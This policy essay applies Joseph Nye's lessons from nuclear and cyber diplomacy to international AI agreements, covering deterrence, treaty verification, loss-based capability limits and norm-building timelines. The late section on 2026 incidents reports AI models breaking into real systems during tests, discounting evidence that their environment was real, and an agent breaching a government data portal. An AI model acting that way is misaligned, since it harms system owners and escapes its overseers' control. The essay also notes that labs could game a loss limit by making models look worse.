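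The threat is credible for now. Frontier data centers are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. But companies have good reasons to improve their security, including keeping terrorists from stealing their models, and defenses against thieves also hinder saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence but warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, only missile strikes will remain and the situation will become dangerously unstable.

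Nye's other two means could work against MAIM. Entanglement discourages sabotage as well as racing, because the American and Chinese economies depend on each other. A country with less to lose may be more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Nye also showed that dependence can provoke an attack, using the example of the American embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor, which led Japanese leaders to fear strangulation if they did not take a risk. Export controls on AI chips might have a similar effect on a government that believed it was about to fall behind permanently.

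Norms are an even more direct obstacle to MAIM. In 2016, Nye favored a taboo on peacetime cyberattacks against civilian infrastructure, which the United States had proposed and a United Nations expert group had begun to support. There would be a strong case for applying it to a data center that serves hospitals and banks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to accept sabotage as self-defense once they understand what superintelligence could do. Until then, a government that carried out MAIM would break a rule that cyber diplomats are trying to establish.

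### From the Baruch Plan to SALT

Nye hoped that rivals could cooperate on some dangers while threatening each other over others. He advised them to begin with issues involving third parties, where both rivals can often gain. This advice followed the order in which governments reached nuclear agreements. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of fissionable raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The first formal agreement was the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) did not produce limits on the superpowers' own arsenals until the 1970s.

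The sequence of agreements supports starting with shared gains more than starting with third parties. Only the Non-Proliferation Treaty was mainly about other countries. Nye thought people could regard the test ban largely as an environmental treaty. Each side could also easily detect the other's atmospheric tests, and the treaty left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. The treaty's history suggests that negotiators should also start with what they can verify.

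In a 2025 study, as Hatz describes it, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" means. They also warn that a plan locking in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals.

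Nye's advice implies that rivals can cooperate against outsiders before they settle their own contest, while Boudreaux and colleagues think the contest has to reach a certain point first. The nuclear record doesn't show which view is right, because by 1968 the superpowers had both a common problem and a rough balance of terror. If Nye's view holds for AI, Washington and Beijing could start cooperating against terrorism now, but if Boudreaux and colleagues are right, talks may achieve little while either government still hopes to win.

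Nye's advice fits biological terrorism best. An epidemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI would spread across borders, so neither government would gain from letting it happen. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise see a shared interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. The two governments could warn each other about groups trying to use AI to make pathogens, and agree on tests that developers run before releasing a model. They would have to be careful about which details they shared, since a full account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen could help others do the same.

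Cooperation against crime is harder, because governments sometimes find criminals useful. Nye observed in 2011 that Russia had encouraged "patriotic hackers" and that its authorities became less tolerant only as criminals began to attack Russian targets. He hoped that states would accept responsibility for attacks crossing their territory and help investigate them. That would help against AI-assisted fraud, but a government that benefits from some of the hackers in its territory has less reason to cooperate than one facing an epidemic.

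Even a rule aimed at terrorists can affect the main rivals unequally. An agreement not to publish the weights of dangerous models would burden Chinese companies most, since they release the strongest open models. The Chinese government might see it as the Soviet government saw the Baruch Plan. Negotiators could reduce this problem by starting with measures that burden neither side much, such as sharing warnings and helping with investigations, and leaving model releases for later.

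### Checking an AI agreement

Nye thought verification was the main obstacle to limits on the rivals themselves in cyberspace. Russia had long sought a treaty that would ban hiding malicious code in other countries' systems for use in war. American officials replied that nobody could verify or enforce it. Nye also feared that such a treaty would restrain law-abiding countries more than corrupt ones. In 2016 he added that a single line of code may separate a weapon from a harmless program, and that the same program can be either, depending on who is using it. Inspectors could hardly prove that a country had no stockpile of cyber weapons, and even if they did, the country could quickly build one. He therefore wanted governments to prohibit attacks on certain targets rather than prohibit certain weapons.

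AI models are also software, but training the largest ones takes thousands of specialized chips. Mauricio Baker built on this difference in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which examined verification under three types of nuclear agreements. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to levels that nuclear inspectors had managed. Engineers would need secure, affordable ways to check what chips had done without revealing companies' secrets. Governments would also need to build a partial verification system early, so that they could complete it quickly if they reached an agreement.

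In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programs. If one method failed, another might still catch a violation. But some of the technology did not yet exist, and nobody had tested the rest against a determined state.

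Hendrycks and Khoja mention location verification and AI-assisted inspections of data centers as possible measures. A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must come from less than 1,500 kilometers away. This could reveal that someone had smuggled a chip to another continent, but not whether a company was using it to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, since the same hardware can do both.

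### What could an inspector count?

A 2026 proposal shows how hard it is to choose what to measure. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

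Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely word fragments the model is choosing between at each step, and its logarithm is called the loss. Both are lower when the model gives a higher probability to the fragment that comes next. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so small changes in perplexity can accompany very large changes in what a model can do.

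Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test a model. And a limit on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the figures he used, with capability measured on Anthropic's internal index:

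| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Cheating would also be easy, because a laboratory would need a bad score to stay within the limit, and it is easier to make a model look worse at a test than better. Each laboratory measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders could not compare the results. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier.

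SALT negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines but not the warheads inside the missiles. Both sides kept adding warheads to each launcher, and Nye judged that the agreements did little to control the number of weapons. A limit on loss could fail in the same way if developers stayed within it and put their effort into reinforcement learning.

Chips are the closest thing AI has to missile launchers. An inspector can count the chips in a data center and measure its electricity use, then use both to work out the most computing it can do. But better algorithms can improve a model without more chips, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its limit on training compute. It would also have to count the compute used for reinforcement learning and research experiments, not just for the first stage of training.

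Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how a company divides its compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its AI agents. An inspector could check the division of compute against machine records. The other two require more judgment, since people can reasonably disagree about how to divide credit for a discovery between the researcher who asked the question and the model that answered it.

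Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, which would give them much better evidence than satellite photographs gave SALT's monitors. But they may not be able to share much of it. METR could share its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the supporting evidence, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. A rival government could use it in the same way, so that government would have to either trust the inspectors' word or wait for the tools Baker wanted, which could confirm that a laboratory was complying without showing how its models work.

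## How slowly governments learn and agree on norms

Inspectors can only check a limit that governments have already agreed on, and Nye thought rivals usually take decades to agree on one. Four of his ten lessons describe what happens before they do.

### Shared beliefs before cooperation

Nye used Winston Churchill and Nikita Khrushchev to illustrate a concurrence of beliefs, in which rivals reach the same conclusion separately before they cooperate on it. In 1955, Churchill said that the atomic bomb had left war within human control but that the hydrogen bomb had not, and he predicted that "safety will be the sturdy child of terror." Khrushchev recalled that when he became Soviet party leader and learned the facts about nuclear power, he could not sleep for several days. He slept again once he was convinced that nobody could ever use these weapons, though he still thought his country had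 to be prepared. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did not jointly declare that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" until 1985, thirty years after Churchill's speech.

Nye thought that Washington and Moscow had also separately come to fear accidents and false alarms, the spread of nuclear weapons, and the cost of the arms race. In his 1987 paper, he had included a fifth area, the structure of each side's deterrent forces, and found that the degree of learning varied by area. He also argued there that learning helps to create rules between rivals, and that these rules then affect what the rivals learn.

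It is hard to know what a government believes. In 1965, according to the notes to Nye's 1987 paper, a Soviet general called it a dangerous illusion that thermonuclear war could still serve politics, while a Soviet lieutenant colonel warned that ruling out victory would lead to "moral disarmament." Nye also cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who suspected that moral and public relations concerns restrained American officials more than fear of escalation did. If Gaddis was right, the superpowers may have behaved alike for different reasons.

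A norm can still grow from shared conduct. Nye (2017), in *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict*, recounted that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Eisenhower in 1954 and 1955 that defending Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam and islands near Taiwan would require nuclear weapons. Eisenhower refused to use them, partly because he feared unintended consequences. Over time, this prudence became a norm against using nuclear weapons at all. Yet Eisenhower would not promise never to use them first, because he wanted the threat to offset the Soviet advantage in conventional forces.

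### Crises and repeated dealings

Nye's main example of sudden learning is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to war, and both drew lessons about cooperation. In June 1963, Kennedy gave a speech at American University that laid the basis for the test ban talks, and the two governments signed the treaty that August.

Rivals can also draw opposite lessons from the same crisis. *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia* (Khan and Jacobs, 2014) distinguishes factual learning, such as knowing what a nuclear explosion does, from inferential learning, such as deciding what the weapons are good for politically. India and Pakistan massed troops against each other in 2001 and 2002. India concluded that a long mobilization could force Pakistan to change its policy, while Pakistan concluded that its own mobilization and nuclear weapons had deterred India.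 Khan and Jacobs call these lessons "different and exaggerated" and point out that outside intervention may have prevented a war.

Nye thought governments could learn without a crisis. Rivals who expect to keep dealing with each other can learn that cooperation benefits them, as players do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both lose if both cheat. Suppose a government scores 3 points in each round when both cooperate, 1 when both cheat, and 5 when it alone cheats. If the victim never cooperates again, the cheater gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if each round matters to the government at least half as much as the one before it. Nye called this expectation of future dealings the "shadow of the future." He thought it might lead to informal limits on cyber espionage, although no treaty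 could enforce such limits.

### Issues, soldiers, and civilians

The United States and the Soviet Union settled issues one at a time. They avoided fighting each other directly and, by the early 1960s, largely respected each other's sphere of influence in Europe. They set up a hotline between their capitals in 1963, began cooperating against proliferation in the mid-1960s, and agreed on measures to prevent nuclear accidents and incidents at sea in the early 1970s. Limits on their own arsenals came last. For cyber, Nye recommended splitting the broad term "attacks" into specific actions and negotiating about each separately.

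Nye also wanted military officers to take part in international talks, because their job is to assume the worst and they don't necessarily learn what civilians learn. Early in the SALT talks, Soviet commanders complained that the Americans discussed sensitive military information in front of Soviet civilians. This practice spread information within the Soviet government. Soviet officers knew little about how Congress could affect an agreement, and Nye thought the talks helped produce a more sophisticated generation of them. In 2011 he recommended including Chinese officers in talks about cyber. He believed that China's leaders had firm political control of the military but weak control of its operations, so a promise by diplomats might not change what military hackers did.

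### Where the twenty years come from

Nye returned to the nuclear timetable repeatedly after 2011. The dates of the main agreements only loosely fit the twenty-year adjustment period he described to The CyberWire:

| Step | Year | Years after Hiroshima | Years after the first Soviet test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline and Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | 18 | 14 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 23 | 19 |
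| First SALT agreements | 1972 | 27 | 23 |
| Reagan–Gorbachev statement | 1985 | 40 | 36 |

These intervals had more to do with the rivalry between the two governments than with slow recognition of the danger. Miller quotes a newspaper column that Eleanor Roosevelt wrote two days after Hiroshima, warning that the next war might destroy whole peoples. The Baruch Plan followed within a year. Twenty years is therefore a misleading estimate of how long governments need to understand a technology. They may understand it quickly and still wait for the balance of power to shift or for a crisis to frighten them.

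Miller's contrast between the sudden arrival of nuclear weapons and the gradual spread of the Internet also shows why it is hard to apply the same timetable to cyber, which has no single event to count from. Nye counted from the late 1990s, when economies began to depend on the Internet, which put the twenty-year mark in the late 2010s. That starting point is reasonable, but as with his 2011 comparison, a different one would change the result, so his prediction is hard to prove wrong.

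### What happened to cyber norms

Russia wanted a treaty, but it agreed instead with the United States and thirteen other countries to set up a group of government experts at the UN, which first met in 2004. The group's July 2015 report proposed norms for peacetime, including one against attacking civilian infrastructure. The G20 endorsed the report, and the General Assembly endorsed its 11 voluntary norms that December.

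The same month, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. The attack was widely attributed to Russia, which had helped write the norms. Nye noted that Russia might say a peacetime norm did not apply to its conflict with Ukraine. He found it more significant that nobody had raised the attack for debate as a possible breach of the report. In *US-Russian Cyber Stability Needs ‘Drunken Party’ Approach*, Nye (2021) wrote that Moscow seemed to have violated the spirit of a document it had just approved. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Russian hackers aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and caused damage that some estimate at $10 billion.

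In *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?* (Foreign Affairs, 2022), Nye replied to skeptics that violations can weaken a norm without making it irrelevant. A norm lets other governments hold the violator accountable and makes it easier to recruit allies for a response. He is right that people often break useful rules. But if we take compliance as proof that a norm works and violations only as signs that it is still developing, no evidence could show that the norm has failed. One fair test is whether violators face consequences, and by Nye's own account the consequences for Russia were initially very minor.

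In September 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama pledged not to support commercial cyber theft. The effect of this pledge is easier to test because FireEye, a private American security firm, had been counting intrusions. It studied 182 compromises of American targets by 72 Chinese groups. According to its figures, published in The Cipher Brief, operations fell from more than 60 in 2013 to just over 30 by early 2015, and then from about two dozen around the time of the pledge to a handful afterward. More than half of the decline came before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused that part, but the American indictments and the threat of sanctions may have.

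China's behavior may also have changed less than the decline suggests. In June 2016, Fortune quoted an American official who was not ready to say that China was fully complying. FireEye had found at least two American firms hacked that year, though it had seen no evidence of stolen data. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that Chinese hackers might have become stealthier or moved to other targets. Kaspersky Labs had reported that Chinese hacking of Russian defense, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. MIT Technology Review reported a theory that purely commercial theft had never been a priority for China's central government, in which case Xi would have given up little. In December 2018, when the US Justice Department indicted two hackers it linked to Chinese intelligence, American officials said that China had broken its promise.

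Even so, China made a similar deal with Britain a month later, and the G20 accepted the norm in November 2015. Lawfare, a site on national security law, concluded that security companies can encourage governments to keep their pledges by giving them evidence that the other side is keeping its own.

Nye described a standard theory in which norms begin with advocates, spread rapidly after a tipping point, and finally become habits, with domestic consequences for breaking them. He placed cyber norms mostly at the first stage, perhaps entering the second. He also acknowledged that nobody can measure time in this cycle, that it may not be a cycle at all, and that norms can regress when relations between states worsen. The next group of experts failed to agree on a report in 2017, but in 2021 a working group open to every UN member reaffirmed the norms. After twenty years, cyber diplomacy had produced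 voluntary rules that states followed inconsistently, whereas nuclear diplomacy had produced a binding test ban that the superpowers generally kept.

### AI moves faster than the timetable

Diplomats negotiating over AI are unlikely to have twenty years. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. If that pace held for eighteen years, the time between Hiroshima and the test ban, models would improve as much as in thirty-six years at the earlier rate. METR studied only one company, and the pace may not last, but even if progress were much slower, negotiators would end up discussing models that no longer mattered.

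Nye (2024) wrote that technology moves faster than diplomacy, especially when companies compete intensely. He reported that the main conclusion of that year's Aspen Strategy Group meeting was that governments had to speed up, but he did not say how much faster they could go.

Governments may also give less weight to future dealings over AI than they did over nuclear weapons. Repeated dealings encourage cooperation only while both sides expect them to continue. A government that thinks superintelligence will settle the contest permanently has little reason to care about its reputation afterward. Persuading rivals that no single advance will end the competition might therefore do more for cooperation than persuading them that AI is dangerous.

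### Did the 2026 intrusions teach anyone?

If learning comes from crises, the AI agent intrusions of 2026 gave governments a chance to learn early. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the Internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions by their own models. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reported that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor.

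European regulators responded too. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) said the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, though some lawyers thought a research exemption meant the law didn't cover such tests. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

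These are ordinary regulatory responses to companies, and they came within months. After the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, two leaders who had nearly destroyed each other's countries started negotiating. A closer parallel to the intrusions is the American hydrogen bomb test that showered the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat, with fallout in 1954. In both cases, a test accidentally harmed outsiders. Miller describes the international outcry that followed the 1954 accident, including attempts to condemn the United States at the United Nations. The test ban came nine years later. On that precedent, the intrusions might start a campaign for rules but would not by themselves produce an agreement between rivals.

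People can also draw different lessons from the same report on the intrusions, as they could from the South Asian crisis. Someone who blames the configuration error will want better-isolated test environments. Anthropic also found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and someone more worried about that may want to slow development until researchers can explain it.

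### Agreement among the laboratories

The leaders of the main American laboratories seemed to converge on the need for a slowdown in 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for one in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. OpenAI proposed its own limits the same day.

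This looks like concurrence without cooperation, since the laboratories agreed on the danger but kept competing. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One company can do little by pausing alone, which is a reason to coordinate.

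Churchill and Khrushchev's agreement was good evidence that the danger was real, because they reached their conclusion separately and against their interest in winning. Agreement among AI laboratory leaders is weaker evidence, because they read each other's essays and share commercial interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The atomic energy industry's history makes that suspicion reasonable, even if the leaders are sincere.

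The strength of Sacks's objection depends on which companies a proposal would burden. It applies most strongly to risk assessments and outside tests, which would burden small laboratories most. A mandatory wait before using a much stronger model would mainly burden the leading companies and could give others time to catch up, so it would be odd for an incumbent to want one. A legislature could address most of the objection by exempting companies that do not train frontier models.

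Nye was writing about governments. The laboratories had agreed on the plan, but the government had not, since an adviser to the president was calling it self-serving. Rival governments would also have to agree.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that position in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

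The Biden–Xi statement follows Nye's pattern. Neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, so each could say so without giving anything up. The Reagan–Gorbachev statement also put an existing restraint into words, but it came forty years after Hiroshima, while the Biden–Xi statement came only two years after the release of ChatGPT. The Biden–Xi statement included no means of verification and did not address the competition to build better models. It also left open how much AI systems may shape the warnings and advice that reach a leader, which could affect the decision even if a human formally makes it.

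Nye's advice about soldiers suggests bringing military officers into talks on AI. Diplomats and White House officials led the Geneva talks, but officers will decide how AI fits into warning systems and battle plans. Company engineers also know things about AI that diplomats and officers don't. Officials can be far behind, as when the Australian government did not hear about an intrusion into its own data for three months. Bringing engineers into the talks would carry a risk that SALT's generals did not pose, because the engineers' employers have a financial stake in the outcome.

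### Is there enough time?

The nuclear and cyber records both support doubts that governments can learn quickly enough. Narrow norms can come early, as the 2024 statement did, but early norms tend to require the parties to give up little. The norm that Nye thought strongest in cyberspace was the one against disrupting the system of Internet addresses, which every major government needs. By limiting the training of more powerful models, governments would give up an advantage, and the nuclear powers took 27 years to accept limits of that kind.

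The other reply is that AI provides far more evidence from use than nuclear weapons did, since developers observe failures every week. But much of this evidence stays inside companies, and it soon goes out of date. An intrusion in June is evidence about the models in use in June, and the company may have replaced them by the time a regulator finishes investigating. Prompt incident reporting would therefore be a good early norm, since it takes little effort and makes other agreements easier to reach.

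The timing of the test ban suggests that governments could also prepare for a crisis that speeds up learning. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty only ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, partly because their negotiators had been discussing a ban since 1958 and had already identified which tests they could detect. If an AI crisis frightens the American and Chinese governments, they will be able to act that quickly only if officials have already worked out what to propose.
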